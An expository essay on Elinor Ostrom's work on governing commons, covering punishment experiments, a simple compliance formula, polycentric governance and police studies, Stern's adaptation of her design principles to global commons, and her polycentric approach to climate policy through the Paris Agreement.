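The power to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities. In the other five, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Players everywhere punished those who gave less than they did, and the severity of that punishment varied only modestly between cities. Cities differed much more in how often players punished people who had given at least as much as they had, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, while in some other cities players treated generous members as harshly as free riders. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its players contributed, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

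Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment, in which players punish people who gave at least as much as they did. Across the whole sample, players who had just lost tokens to punishment became more likely to punish in this way, and they had most reason to suspect high contributors of having punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also mention competitiveness and resentment of people who make others look bad. Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries where residents were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker.

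Private punishment is not a dependable substitute for public enforcement. It seems to work best where formal enforcement already works well, which weakens the hope that communities can police themselves where the state has failed. The researchers saw this as a reason why modern societies leave punishment to the state. However, the players could not talk, choose the penalties, or find out who had punished them and why. The long-lasting commons allowed all of this, so the experiment is better evidence about anonymous retaliation than about a water court that sits in public every Thursday. Students in a laboratory are also a narrow sample from which to judge a country.

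### A condition for keeping the rule

A short calculation brings these findings together. Suppose an actor can gain an amount G by breaking a rule once. With probability p the others find out. He then pays a sanction S and loses their future cooperation, which is worth V to him today. If he keeps the rule, he has V. If he breaks it, he has on average G + V − p(S + V). Keeping the rule is therefore at least as good when

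**G ≤ p × (S + V)**

In words, the one-time gain must be no more than the chance of detection times the sum of the sanction and the lost cooperation.

Suppose an irrigator could save crops worth 100 by stealing a turn of water, and the fine is 5. Being a member in good standing is worth 20 to him in each later season, and after each season there is a 90 per cent chance that he will farm there for another. The value of future cooperation is then 20 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 180.

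| Situation | p | S | V | p × (S + V) | With 100 to gain, he |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 5 | 180 | 92.5 | steals |
| Fine three times as large | 0.5 | 15 | 180 | 97.5 | steals |
| Original fine, better monitoring | 0.6 | 5 | 180 | 111 | complies |
| Better monitoring, but only a 50% chance of another season | 0.6 | 5 | 20 | 15 | steals |

Tripling the fine does less here than a modest improvement in monitoring, because an irrigator who is caught risks losing all the benefits of future cooperation as well as having to pay the fine. This helps explain how fines of a few pennies could be enough in Castellón, where families expected to share a canal for generations. In the last row, the fine would have to rise to about 147 to deter the irrigator from taking the water. Newcomers and people who expect to leave soon need much heavier sanctions.

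Most of Ostrom's design principles raise one of these terms:

- Monitoring by users, or by people who answer to them, raises p.
- Graduated sanctions raise S for those who offend repeatedly. A small first fine does little by itself, but neighbours may be readier to report an offence when the penalty won't ruin the offender, and that raises p.
- Clear boundaries raise V, and so do rules that fit the place and share benefits fairly, since they make membership worth keeping.
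- A say in the rules lets members remove those that make cheating unusually profitable, which lowers G.
- Recognition by the state protects p and S, since officials then let local monitoring and fines stand. Nested institutions extend detection and sanctions to offences that cross from one group's territory into another's.

Cheap ways to settle disputes matter for another reason. Suppose that the group wrongly punishes people who kept the rule with probability q. Honest members then face some risk of losing S + V too, and the condition becomes

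**G ≤ (p − q) × (S + V)**

The fallible authority in the herders' game is a special case, with G = 1, S = 2, V = 0 and q = 1 − p. The same formula explains why punishment failed in some of the 16 cities. Where players punish cooperators as often as free riders, p − q is zero, and no fine is large enough to make cooperation the better choice. A quick and trusted hearing lowers q, the chance that a cooperator is punished.

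Outside enforcement can fail when detection is too rare, as a field experiment in Colombia that Ostrom described in her Nobel lecture showed. Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis asked villagers who depended on local forests to play a version of the commons game. In five villages, the players could talk between rounds. In five others, the experimenters limited use to the best level for the group, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty that the other players would not hear about. Because the penalty was private, offenders did not risk their reputations, and a fine would have had to be 16 times the gain to deter a selfish player. These players took more from the forest than those who could talk but had no rule. That inspection rate is realistic for a poor rural district, but the experiment did not test a well-staffed inspectorate.

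The condition applies to people who care only about their own payoff, and many people care about more than that. Players in the talking treatment kept most of their promises although nobody could identify or fine a cheat. The condition also assumes that cooperation ends once an offence is discovered. Ostrom found no commons whose users reacted that drastically, and the laboratory players didn't either. An offender usually loses only part of V and can earn it back, so groups need either better detection or heavier sanctions than the formula implies.

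### From one group to many centres

The argument so far concerns one group whose members can watch one another. A polycentric system contains many groups that have to deal with each other, although none of them is in charge. A metropolitan area, for example, contains dozens of governments, and the world has nearly two hundred states.

The word "polycentric" comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, who used it in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). Science was his main example. Each scientist chooses a problem based on what others have published, and their work fits together although no director assigns it. Polanyi thought that no planner could coordinate this work, because nobody understands enough of every field to decide what each scientist should do next.

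When Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren applied the word "polycentric" to American cities in 1961, they treated whether formally independent centres actually work together as a question to settle case by case. The centres might compete, sign contracts, cooperate on joint projects or take their conflicts to some central body, and to the extent that they did so in a regular way, one could call them a system. Vincent Ostrom's later definition also required general rules. An area with many independent authorities is therefore fragmented rather than polycentric if those authorities ignore one another.

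A small town that needs a crime laboratory illustrates how the adjustment works. It has too few cases to keep its own laboratory busy, so it buys the service from the county under a contract. If the work is slow, the town can switch to another supplier. Lakewood, near Los Angeles, made this its general method when it incorporated in 1954 and bought most of its services from the county. Ostrom noted that a neighbourhood inside a large city cannot do this, because it has no government of its own to sign or cancel contracts.

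Competition adds pressure from residents, who can compare their town with the next one and move if they prefer the other's mix of taxes and services. Officials can also copy a neighbour's successful policy, provided they can see how well it works. That requires comparable information, such as crime figures that every town counts in the same way, and a larger government is often best placed to collect it. Courts can settle disputes when a county breaks a contract or one town's sewage flows into another's water supply. Governments therefore also have reason to keep the rules, since a town that cheats its partners may have to pay damages and may find that nobody will deal with it next time.

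Ostrom thought this arrangement made it easier to learn which rules work. She regarded every policy as an experiment that might fail, since nobody can predict exactly how a new rule will work. If fifty towns try different rules, a bad rule hurts one town, and the others can copy any that succeed. She also wanted larger bodies to overlap with these small units to resolve conflicts, gather scientific knowledge, check how local systems perform, and regulate resources that span more than one locality.

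Each of these mechanisms has a weakness. Moving house is easier for the rich than for the poor. Towns that compete for employers may lower their standards instead of improving their services. A policy that suits one place can fail in another that copies it. The case for polycentric governance therefore depends on how well such systems perform in practice, which the Ostroms and their colleagues were able to study in American policing.

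### What the police studies found

Reformers in the 1960s and 1970s wanted to merge the many police departments of American metropolitan areas into a few large ones, because they expected small departments to duplicate work and waste money. Elinor Ostrom and her students began testing this in Indianapolis in 1970. They compared three small suburbs that had their own police with similar adjoining neighbourhoods served by the much larger city department. They asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, how fast the police had come and how they rated the service. The small departments generally did better. Later work in Chicago found that the police departments of poor, mostly Black villages compared well with the city police in similar neighbourhoods, despite far smaller budgets.

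The team then studied 80 metropolitan areas. Each had many police departments, but two departments rarely supplied the same service to the same people. Ostrom reported that, for services officers deliver directly to the public, the most efficient departments in areas with many producers got more output from the same resources than the most efficient departments in areas with few.

Radio communication and criminal laboratory analysis showed the opposite pattern. Areas were more efficient when a few producers supplied these services to everyone. This makes sense because laboratories and radio networks have high fixed costs, which many departments can share. A patrol officer's effectiveness depends a good deal on knowing the streets and the people, and a bigger headquarters adds little to that knowledge. The best arrangement was therefore a mixture of sizes. A single merged department would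 have gained the benefits of large scale in the laboratory but lost those of small scale in patrol.

This is good evidence that many overlapping authorities need not be chaotic, but it doesn't settle whether they are fair. A department can be very efficient in a rich suburb while a poorer town next door struggles to pay for any police. Technical efficiency, which measures output per unit of input, doesn't capture that difference. Towns also weren't assigned to large or small departments at random, so other differences between them could have affected the results, though the choice of adjoining neighbourhoods in Indianapolis reduced this problem. All the departments worked under state law, and state courts could hear their disputes.

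### The courts behind the commons

That dependence on courts raises a doubt about the whole argument, because self-governing communities that can always call on a state may still be relying on Leviathan in the background. The groundwater basins near Los Angeles, which Ostrom first studied for her doctorate, are the best case for examining this doubt.

Cities, water companies and other landowners pumped from these basins faster than rain refilled them. Seawater began to seep into the basins along the coast and could have ruined the supply permanently. Each producer had reason to keep pumping, partly because California law was so unclear that anyone who held back might lose the right to the water. In 1937 the city of Pasadena, the largest user of the inland Raymond Basin, sued the other main producers. The court asked a state agency to study the geology and measure how much water people could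 safely take. After the agency reported, all but one of the parties negotiated a settlement in which everyone cut back in proportion to past use. In 1944 the judge made the settlement binding on all parties, including the company that had refused to sign, and California's supreme court upheld the decision in 1949.

Producers in the neighbouring West Basin, on the coast, followed this example, but took much longer because their suit involved hundreds of parties. The suit began in 1945, and they signed an interim agreement ten years later. The agreement took effect only when the owners of a large enough share of the rights had signed, so no producer had to cut back alone. The basins' users also met regularly in a private water association, lobbied the legislature, and persuaded voters to create a special district that could tax pumping to pay for replenishing the groundwater. In each basin,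 a court-appointed watermaster recorded how much every party pumped and published the figures annually.

The state supplied facts that rival producers were willing to trust, bound the holdout company to the settlement, and stood ready to punish anyone who broke it. The users could hardly have done these things alone. In the compliance condition, the watermaster raised p and the court raised S.

Ostrom answered that this kind of support differs from command. The producers started the lawsuits, negotiated the cuts and paid much of the cost, and different basins chose different arrangements. No official designed a plan for the basins and imposed it. State backing also did not guarantee success. Users of the Mojave Desert basins had the same state courts and laws but could not agree. Most of the failed commons that Cox and colleagues reviewed also had state recognition.

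Vincent Ostrom also replied that the American constitution, as he read it, gives no single body the last word on everything, because courts, legislatures, states and the federal government check each other. On this view, the state power behind the basins was another polycentric system at a higher level, not a Leviathan in Hobbes's sense. This describes American government fairly, but a Hobbesian can answer that somebody still has to enforce a judgment when a losing party refuses to obey, and the court's decision was still a command to the company that would not sign.

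The basins are therefore evidence that users can govern themselves under a working legal order, but not that they can do without one. Many of the older commons had less contact with the state, but most could at least rely on somebody to keep the peace and recognise their rights.

Sovereign states cannot rely on this. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so no judge can impose a settlement on a holdout as the California courts did. Foreign inspectors usually need a country's permission to read its meters. These limits keep p and S low, so compliance depends mostly on V, the value of future cooperation. V can be very large, because states trade with each other, form alliances and expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time. But a government may care little about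 future cooperation if it expects to lose office next year or thinks it can manage without the others.

### How polycentric systems fail

Even inside a single country with good courts, having many centres creates problems. Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel, who work in the tradition the Ostroms founded, argued in *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?* (2020) that some of these problems arise from the normal working of such systems rather than from bad luck or outside interference.

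One danger is capture. A mining company may be unable to control a national government but easily dominate the council of a town where it is the only large employer. Defenders of polycentric governance reply that the company would have to capture many councils, but only one central regulator. Which danger is greater depends on how far the harm spreads. If it stays within the town, other centres limit the damage, but if the town's waste flows down a river, one captured council may spoil the water for everyone downstream.

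Gridlock arises when many centres must all agree before anything can change. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described this in the 1980s as the joint-decision trap. He observed that when European Community policy needed the agreement of nearly every member government, an outdated policy could survive because somebody always benefited from it. The Ostroms' cities avoided the trap when each could act alone, so the trap comes more from shared vetoes than from the number of centres. But the freedom to act alone also lets a town ignore harm it causes elsewhere, so designers of such systems have to balance the risk of gridlock against the risk of such harm.

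Overlapping authority also makes it difficult to know whom to blame. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, city, state and federal officials pointed to one another's failures, and residents could not easily tell who should have done what. Voters in a unitary state at least know which government to remove. Overlap can help in an emergency, since one body may act when another fails, but each may also wait for another to act first. Clear duties and published results reduce the confusion, but they require meetings and paperwork, which burden small organisations most.

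Unequal power may be the most serious difficulty, because a diagram of independent centres tends to conceal it. *The Black Box of Power in Polycentric Environmental Governance* (2019), by Tiffany Morrison and colleagues, distinguishes three forms of power. Some actors have power because the law gives it to them. Others have it because they carry out the rules day to day and can decide how strictly to apply them. Others can shape how everyone understands the problem, and therefore which solutions are discussed. An actor with little formal authority may have a great deal of the other two forms.

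Inequality also weakens compliance. Vincent Ostrom's centres adjust to one another because each can refuse to deal with a partner that cheats. If one partner supplies most of what the others need, cutting it off hurts them more than it hurts that partner. They will probably overlook its cheating, which lets it choose when to follow rules that smaller members still have to keep.

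## Do the principles still apply when the commons is global?

States differ in power far more than the towns of one metropolitan area, and no court can compel them to keep an agreement. Michael McGinnis and Ostrom nevertheless argued in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* (1996) that research on small commons is relevant to cooperation between states, for three reasons. First, many local and global problems are similar in substance, such as overfishing in a bay and in an ocean. Second, the participants face choices with the same logical structure, so similar principles should explain successful cooperation. Third, a global regime (the rules and institutions states set up for a subject) is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation.

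### Villagers and states without a ruler

The second reason is the most important to the argument. Two countries that must each decide whether to limit emissions can face the same game as the two herders. Scholars of international relations had long studied this problem as "anarchy", meaning only that no authority stands above states. One of them, Robert Keohane, edited *Local Commons and Global Interdependence* (1995) with Ostrom. They argued that villagers and states face a similar problem, since neither group has a ruler to solve it for them.

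There are fewer states than irrigators in Castellón, so the number of participants need not invalidate the comparison between states and villagers. But a villager who promises to keep two cows off the pasture can do it himself, while a government that promises to cut emissions has to change what millions of drivers, farmers and companies do, and the next government may not feel bound by the promise. Most villagers also had a higher authority to keep the peace, which states lack. The comparison therefore helps more to explain why states find it hard to cooperate than to show that they can.

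The third reason, which doesn't depend on that comparison, is that a forest treaty could repeat the mistakes of earlier state takeovers if governments met their targets by closing woodland that villages had managed well.

### The difficulties Ostrom and her co-authors listed

In 1999 Ostrom and colleagues gave six reasons why a global commons would be harder to govern. One was that the world then had about 6 billion people, and larger numbers make it harder to organise, agree on rules and enforce them. National and local bodies can help with this, but they can also hinder it.

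Cultural diversity makes it harder to find shared interests and understandings, and economic differences between rich and poor countries add to the problem. For example, regulators typically give rights to a resource to those who have used it consistently in the past. Allocating carbon emission rights this way would favour countries that industrialised early and leave later ones to pay for entry. Diversity also helps by preserving many ways of governing a commons.

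Global resources are also linked. Planting a single fast-growing tree species may store carbon but displace the species that lived there before. People have also become more specialised, so each person sees only a few of these connections. Meanwhile, population growth, trade and new technology change conditions so quickly that past lessons become less useful. Past experience is even less useful for the climate because, as Ostrom and colleagues noted, it largely recovers from human disturbance until the disturbance passes some threshold. A long period without serious damage is therefore weak evidence that further emissions are safe.

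In a 2003 article, *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, Thomas Dietz, Ostrom and Paul Stern concluded that local institutions had sustained resources for centuries where communities were stable and sheltered from outside forces, but often failed when change was rapid. Mawelle's fishers, with their new road and rising fish prices, fit that description, and climate change exposes even isolated communities to outside forces.

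The fifth difficulty is that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so some governments can demand special privileges before they join. If a treaty needed all of 190 states to accept it, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all would accept would be only about 15 per cent. Many treaties avoid this problem by taking effect once enough parties have joined, as the West Basin agreement did, but they still do not bind states that refuse to join.

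Last, people who ruined a local resource could sometimes move elsewhere, but there is only one planet, so if a global policy ruins the atmosphere, people cannot move to another and try a different policy.

Ostrom and colleagues accepted that these difficulties reduce confidence in the lessons from small commons, but still saw them as a starting point. Tracking devices and the internet, for instance, let large groups monitor one another in ways that once required living close together. The communication and trust needed would be "beyond precedent, but not beyond possibility". This was more a hope than a finding, and nearly a decade later Ostrom still wrote in *Challenge of Common Pool Resources* (2008) that effective governance had proved harder to establish globally than locally.

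### How local and global commons differ

The 1999 list does not show which design principles the change of scale affects. Stern (2011) examined this in *Design principles for global commons* by comparing the commons Ostrom had studied with the climate, the oceans and other global resources. The table summarizes his comparison.

| | Local commons | Global commons |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Typically tens to thousands of square kilometres | The planet |
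| Number of users | Tens to a few thousand | Millions to billions |
| Awareness of harm | People use the resource on purpose, and much of their living depends on it | Damage is a by-product of other activities |
| Distribution of interests | Most costs of overuse fall on the users | Many costs fall on other places and later generations |
| Culture and institutions | Largely shared | Very diverse |
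| Learning from experience | Feasible, since the resource recovers within a generation and people can compare places | Limited, since recovery is slow, the science is complex and there is one planet |

A herder sees the grass getting thinner, but a driver thinking about getting to work sees nothing that connects his exhaust to a flood on another continent. Pollution is especially easy to ignore because it consists of things the polluter does not value.

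The most damaging difference is probably in how interests are distributed. In the herders' game, both herders gain from mutual restraint. Suppose a country earns 10 from an industry whose emissions cost other countries 30. The world would gain 20 if the industry closed, but the country would lose 10, and better communication would not change that. Those harmed would have to offer the country at least 10 or threaten it with an equal loss, and future generations cannot do either.

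The users' interests also differ. Households cause a good deal of pollution, but large organisations extract and burn most of the fuel, and they have strong short-term reasons to continue. Stern points to parts of the American coal and oil industries that helped create opposition to climate science in order to block limits on emissions. A global company can also escape some of the damage by moving to another country or business, which a Törbel farmer could not easily do.

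Learning fails for several reasons. Carbon dioxide affects the climate for at least a thousand years, and extinction is permanent, so there may be no second chance. The systems are too complicated for most people to understand without help, and they are changing in ways that make past experience misleading.

A large number of users does not by itself prevent learning. In a 2021 article quoted in P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*, David Rozas and colleagues applied Stern's comparison to digital commons such as Wikipedia, whose communities can have hundreds of thousands of participants or more. They found the same conflicts of interest and culture, but concluded that these communities had developed ways to learn and to pass on their practices. Wikipedia is an easier case than the atmosphere because reading an article does not use it up and editors can quickly undo a bad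 change. Its success suggests that the atmosphere's slow recovery is a greater obstacle to learning than the number of people who share it.

### Stern's verdict on the eight principles

Stern thought that most of the principles still applied, but that several needed rewording.

| Ostrom's principle | Does it apply? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | No | Everyone uses the resource |
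| 2. Rules that fit the place | Possibly | Conditions are too varied to specify, and rules are hard to enforce worldwide |
| 3. A say in the rules | Yes, reworded | There are billions of users, and those who gain are often not those who lose |
| 4. Accountable monitors | Yes, reworded | Large users hold much of the information and have reason to underreport |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Yes | Those harmed often have no authority over those responsible |
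| 6. Cheap ways to settle disputes | Yes | The parties share no political system and may live in different centuries |
| 7. Recognition of the right to organise | Yes, reworded | Local users can pass their costs to others |
| 8. Nested institutions | Yes, reworded | Local bodies need help from above as well as permission |

Boundaries let the users of a small commons keep the benefit of their own restraint. Törbel, for example, refused grazing rights to a stranger who bought land. Boundaries fail at the global scale because no country can keep the benefit of its emission cuts from a country that made none. National borders still show which government is responsible for enforcing a promise in which territory, but they do not separate users from outsiders.

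Borders can also divide the resource itself. The term "global commons" traditionally covers areas outside any state's control, such as the high seas. The New Institute's *Planetary commons* describes a proposal to extend the term to every environmental system that regulates the state of the planet, wherever it lies. That would cover the Amazon rainforest, most of which is in Brazil. The proposal makes ecological sense, but it sets the world's interest in the forest against the authority of the states that own it.

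The second principle can work if the rule fits a physical fact about the whole planet. Because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long, the total released over decades matters more than the amount released in any one year. Suppose two countries each emit 100 units a year and promise to reach 50 in 40 years. Both keep their promise, but the one that cuts steadily releases about 3,000 units in that time, while the one that waits until the final year releases nearly 4,000. Stern therefore cites a proposal to replace single-year targets with carbon budgets covering a period such as 40 years.

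In the third principle, Stern replaces "most users" with "the range of interested and affected parties". This includes people who suffer from the damage but cause little of it. It also makes the principle more demanding, because someone must decide who counts as affected and who may speak for them. Future generations can take part only through representatives they did not choose.

Monitors must be accountable to the people affected and independent of the main users, which is difficult when they depend on those users for money or data. Monitoring also has to be global, because otherwise rules may cause leakage, in which a restricted activity moves to a place where the restriction does not apply. Even honest monitors have to decide whose activity to count. If a factory in one country burns coal to make washing machines for another, monitors can assign the emissions to the producer or the buyer,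 and the choice greatly changes each country's apparent responsibility.

### When local autonomy backfires

Ostrom wanted governments to let users make their own rules. That advice works best when the people who make a bad rule suffer from it. A town whose waste flows downriver can shift the harm to others however democratic its government is, and more autonomy would make matters worse. Stern concludes that it may be necessary to restrict local freedom in some respects while allowing it in others, or to give local users their own reason to consider outsiders.

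Reputation can sometimes provide such a reason. Stern cites work by Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski on companies that accept costly environmental standards the law does not require in order to protect their standing with customers and competitors. Publicity about good and bad practices can therefore influence even a multinational company. It probably works less well on a firm that sells raw materials to other firms and has no brand the public would recognise.

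Permission alone may also not be enough. Households often misjudge which actions save the most energy, lack money for better equipment, or cannot find competent installers. Stern therefore wants higher authorities to supply knowledge and other resources as well as delegate power.

Households and towns usually have a national government above them, but states have no higher authority, even though they often pass costs to others. This is a good argument for a Leviathan, since a world government could forbid them to do so without their unanimous consent. Stern considers a world government infeasible. If one existed, it would still have uncertain science and only one planet to learn on. In *Governing the Commons for two decades*, Berge and van Laerhoven (2011) also recount the political scientist Oran Young's description of how public authorities can mismanage a commons: opposing groups block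 decisions, well-organised interests obtain favours, and officials defend outdated rules. A world government could fail in the same ways, and there would be no other government to compare it with.

### The principles Stern added

Stern proposed four further principles for problems that small commons rarely pose. They build on his 2003 article with Dietz and Ostrom, in which the three called for trustworthy information, ways to handle conflict, both formal and informal means of compliance, suitable infrastructure, and institutions that can adapt.

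- *Invest in science.* Irrigators can see when the canal is low, but nobody can see the ocean becoming more acidic. People need research to know what to monitor and which violations matter most. Some of the money should come from sources other than the main users.
- *Combine scientific analysis with broad deliberation.* When forecasts are uncertain, users are tempted to act on the most optimistic one. Stern wants scientists to work with the people affected, who can help to choose the questions and judge what the results mean.
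- *Plan for change.* Institutions should expect to revise their rules as knowledge improves.
- *Engage a variety of institutions.* Governments, companies and private associations can each do things that the others cannot, although Stern acknowledges that finding effective combinations is difficult.

More science will not necessarily produce agreement. Adam Henry and Dietz, whose work Berge and van Laerhoven also summarise, distinguish trust in what others will do from trust in what they report. A farmer in Valencia had little need to trust reports because he could watch the water himself. People who share the climate rely on information from strangers, and Henry and Dietz propose that they trust it more when it fits what they already believe. If they are right, two hostile groups could disagree about as much as before even after better measurements are published, unless each group has some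 reason to trust the people who took them.

Berge and van Laerhoven report a final list of seven principles, which Stern regarded as preliminary. The list mentions sanctions only as one task for the mixture of institutions and has no separate entry for low-cost ways to settle disputes, although Stern judged both to be important. These gaps are serious because a world without a sovereign most obviously lacks ways to enforce rules and settle disputes.

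### Hazards from emerging technologies

Stern extended the same list to new technologies. A technology creates what he calls a common-pool hazard when its use puts people other than the users at risk. For example, a laboratory that engineers microbes may gain knowledge and profit, but people near and far would share the harm if a dangerous microbe escaped.

The comparison with a pasture needs some adjustment. The users are those who develop or apply the technology, and the much larger group exposed to it may have no say in the decision. The nearest equivalent to a dwindling stock of fish or grass is other people's safety, which each new risky use reduces a little.

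Stern reaches the same conclusions about both global resources and technological risks. The boundary principle again does not apply, since a hazard may reach people anywhere. The people affected need a say in the rules, and monitors need to be independent of the developers. Science plays a larger role than in Ostrom's list because the danger may be one nobody has seen yet.

This application illustrates the principles but does not test them. Berge and van Laerhoven note that research on technological risk had developed with little contact with Ostrom's work, citing a major book on the subject whose 60 pages of references omit her. The principle of planning for change also assumes that people will get useful warnings. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that societies can overcome commons problems by learning from experience, but he treats rare catastrophic risks as a different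 type of problem, which people tend to misperceive and mismanage. Stern's approach is therefore more convincing for technologies that cause frequent small accidents than for those whose first serious accident could be a disaster.

### What survives the change of scale

Independent monitoring, participation by those affected, and cooperation between large and small bodies all remain useful in a global commons. But Stern's largest changes to the principles have the weakest evidence behind them. Of the three features that Cox and colleagues linked most strongly to success, Stern keeps accountable monitors, is unsure about rules that fit local conditions, and drops clear boundaries. Cox and colleagues' figures come mainly from smaller commons and may not hold for the planet, but they give reason to doubt that a list that omits clear boundaries will work as well as the original.

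Small organisations can still contribute to solving a large problem. Some studies that Stern worked on found that American energy conservation programmes run by community groups or town-owned utilities did better than similar ones run by larger and more distant bodies. People may have trusted a local sponsor more, but the places that organised such programmes may also have been keener to save energy already. These programmes had to persuade households to accept an offer that often saved them money, which is easier than persuading a coal company to close a profitable mine.

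Ostrom derived her principles from commons that had lasted, but Stern had few global successes to draw on for his. Towns, provinces and countries can at least try different policies and compare the results, and Ostrom based her proposal for climate change on such efforts.

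## What did Ostrom propose for climate change, and has it worked?

Ostrom's World Bank paper appeared in October 2009, two months before governments met in Copenhagen and failed to agree on a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol. She proposed that countries, provinces, towns, firms and households start cutting emissions at once instead of waiting for such an agreement. Other scholars took up the idea, and Cole wrote in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (2015) that she "led the way". Many governments have since acted much as she advised, some for their own reasons, so her expectations can now be compared with results.

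### The case for acting at many levels

Ostrom began with the sources of emissions, such as families heating houses, firms lighting offices and towns burying waste. The people who decide how to do these things rarely take part in treaty negotiations. She cited an estimate that American families could cut their emissions by around 30 per cent by insulating their homes better and buying fuel-efficient cars. Buildings accounted for almost 40 per cent of US emissions. A treaty can reduce these emissions only if very many people change what they do.

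Many of the changes also benefit the people who make them. Berkeley, in California, paid the upfront cost of solar panels and insulation for property owners, who repaid the city through a special tax over 20 years. If an owner sold the building, the buyer took over the payments. Applicants claimed the whole $1.5 million pilot fund within ten minutes. Cleaner air is another local benefit. In 51 American metropolitan areas, fine-particle pollution fell by about a third between 1979 and 2000, which added about four months to average life expectancy. Ostrom credited local governments with much of this improvement, although federal monitoring and air-quality standards also helped.

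Local benefits change the incentives in the commons problem. Suppose a town can spend 10 on cleaner heating that spares the rest of the world 30 in climate damage. If lower fuel bills and cleaner air are worth 12 to the residents, the town gains by acting even if nobody else does. If they are worth only 6, the town loses 4, although the world would gain 26. Local benefits can therefore lead towns to make the cheapest cuts without any agreement, but the free-rider problem remains for more expensive ones.

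People will make expensive cuts in emissions only if they believe that others are doing their share. Ostrom thought it would be hard to build this trust through a purely global policy, because a family can't see what firms on the other side of the world are doing. It can more easily observe people nearby. In 2008 the electricity utility in Sacramento began sending 35,000 randomly chosen customers a statement that compared their energy use with that of 100 similar homes. Customers who did well got a smiley face. After six months, those who received the comparison had reduced their energy use by 2 per cent more than those with ordinary bills. The random selection makes this good evidence that comparison changes behaviour. But the change was small, and we can learn little from it about how a government reacts to figures from another country.

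Forests provided evidence about more demanding forms of restraint. Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom had studied 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries. They found that regular monitoring by the group itself mattered more for the condition of the forest than how much members trusted one another, how heavily they depended on the forest, or whether they had a formal organisation. Ostrom concluded that existing trust is not enough without monitoring.

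Governments running parallel policies can also learn from one another. In October 2005, 18 large cities sent representatives to London to compare measures, including the £8 charge for driving into the city centre during business hours. Their network later became the C40 group, whose members pledged to match or beat the Kyoto standards. But governments can also copy a policy before its results are known. Colorado passed a law in 2008 letting its towns adopt programmes like Berkeley's, but Berkeley took its first applications only in November of that year, so nobody could yet have known how much energy the programme would save.

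Ostrom did not present her proposals as a replacement for global policy. She wrote that many of the problems with existing efforts came from the lack of effective international policies, and that even a wealthy country acting alone would achieve far too little. She also did not expect an effective polycentric system to develop soon. She complained that policy writers closely examined the failures of small units but hardly looked at those of large ones.

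### Expensive mistakes by large authorities

Some of her examples came from fisheries. In the late 1980s, cod fishers in Newfoundland warned that the stock was close to collapse, but the Canadian government trusted its own model of how quickly the fish reproduced. The model was wrong, and in 1992 the stock collapsed and the government had to ban fishing. The European Union makes fisheries policy for all its members, and in 2003, 22 per cent of the catch from the stocks it managed came from stocks already too small to fish sustainably.

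The most costly example involved the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism. Under this scheme, a project in a developing country could earn credits for emissions it prevented and sell them to buyers in rich countries, who could count them towards their own targets. A country might build a wind farm instead of a coal power station and sell the credits to cover the extra cost.

A large share of the credits instead came from destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when factories make a common refrigerant. Destroying the gas is cheap, but the credits for doing so were worth more than the factories' ordinary products, so some manufacturers produced more of it to be paid for destroying it. Ostrom quotes Benjamin Sovacool and Marilyn Brown's summary of research at Stanford University, according to which payments for these credits exceeded €4.7 billion, while dealing with the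 gas would have cost only about €100 million.

This is strong evidence that a global scheme can waste money, but it is less clear that its scale was to blame. A small carbon market could set the same bad price, though it would waste less. The mechanism also relied on many private developers, certifiers and buyers pursuing their own interests, which makes it an odd example of central control. A world authority with power over the factories could have ordered them to destroy the gas. Smaller bodies also write poor rules. Ostrom describes a Californian registry that counted forest thinning as an emission, even though thinning can prevent a much bigger fire. If the whole forest burned down, the registry lowered its record of the stored carbon but counted no emissions from the fire.

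### The problems Ostrom conceded

Ostrom identified four weaknesses in a system where many authorities act separately, and she discussed leakage first. If the EU makes its chemical firms pay for emissions, production may move to a country without such a charge, and ships then burn more fuel to bring the chemicals back. Leakage can also occur without any firm relocating. Restricting logging in one region reduces the supply of timber and raises its price, which gives landowners elsewhere a reason to clear more forest.

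Inconsistent policies are another difficulty, because a firm's cleaner technology may meet the rules in only a few places, and sales there may not repay the investment. Free riding also remains, because many governments and companies keep increasing their emissions while others cut theirs. Ostrom accepted that it is legitimate to argue about who caused climate change, and so who should pay most, but she suspected that some people making these arguments wanted a reason to do nothing.

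Finally, somebody has to certify that a project reduces emissions. A review of 93 randomly chosen projects under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism found that most of the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge, had too much work and spent only a few hours on each case. Weak certification is therefore not just a problem of small units. Ostrom wanted more money for monitoring and evaluation, which would help with certification and make leakage easier to detect, but she offered no way to make an unwilling government contribute.

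### The Paris Agreement and the regime complex

Ostrom died in 2012, three years before governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The Kyoto Protocol had set binding targets for rich countries only, whereas under the Paris Agreement every member chooses its own target and reports on its progress. Every five years, each member submits a new pledge, which should go further than the last, and members assess their collective progress. The agreement resembles Ostrom's scheme in that many governments act by their own rules, can see what the others do and have repeated chances to respond.

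The differences are also large. The parties to the agreement are national governments, so a town or a company has no vote, however much it emits or cuts. Governments compile their own emissions figures, and the experts who review them cannot penalise anyone. The compliance condition for self-governed groups is that the gain from breaking a rule must not exceed p × (S + V). The agreement is mostly designed to raise p, the chance that others notice. The formal sanction, S, is zero, so a government that misses its target risks only its reputation and the goodwill of its partners.

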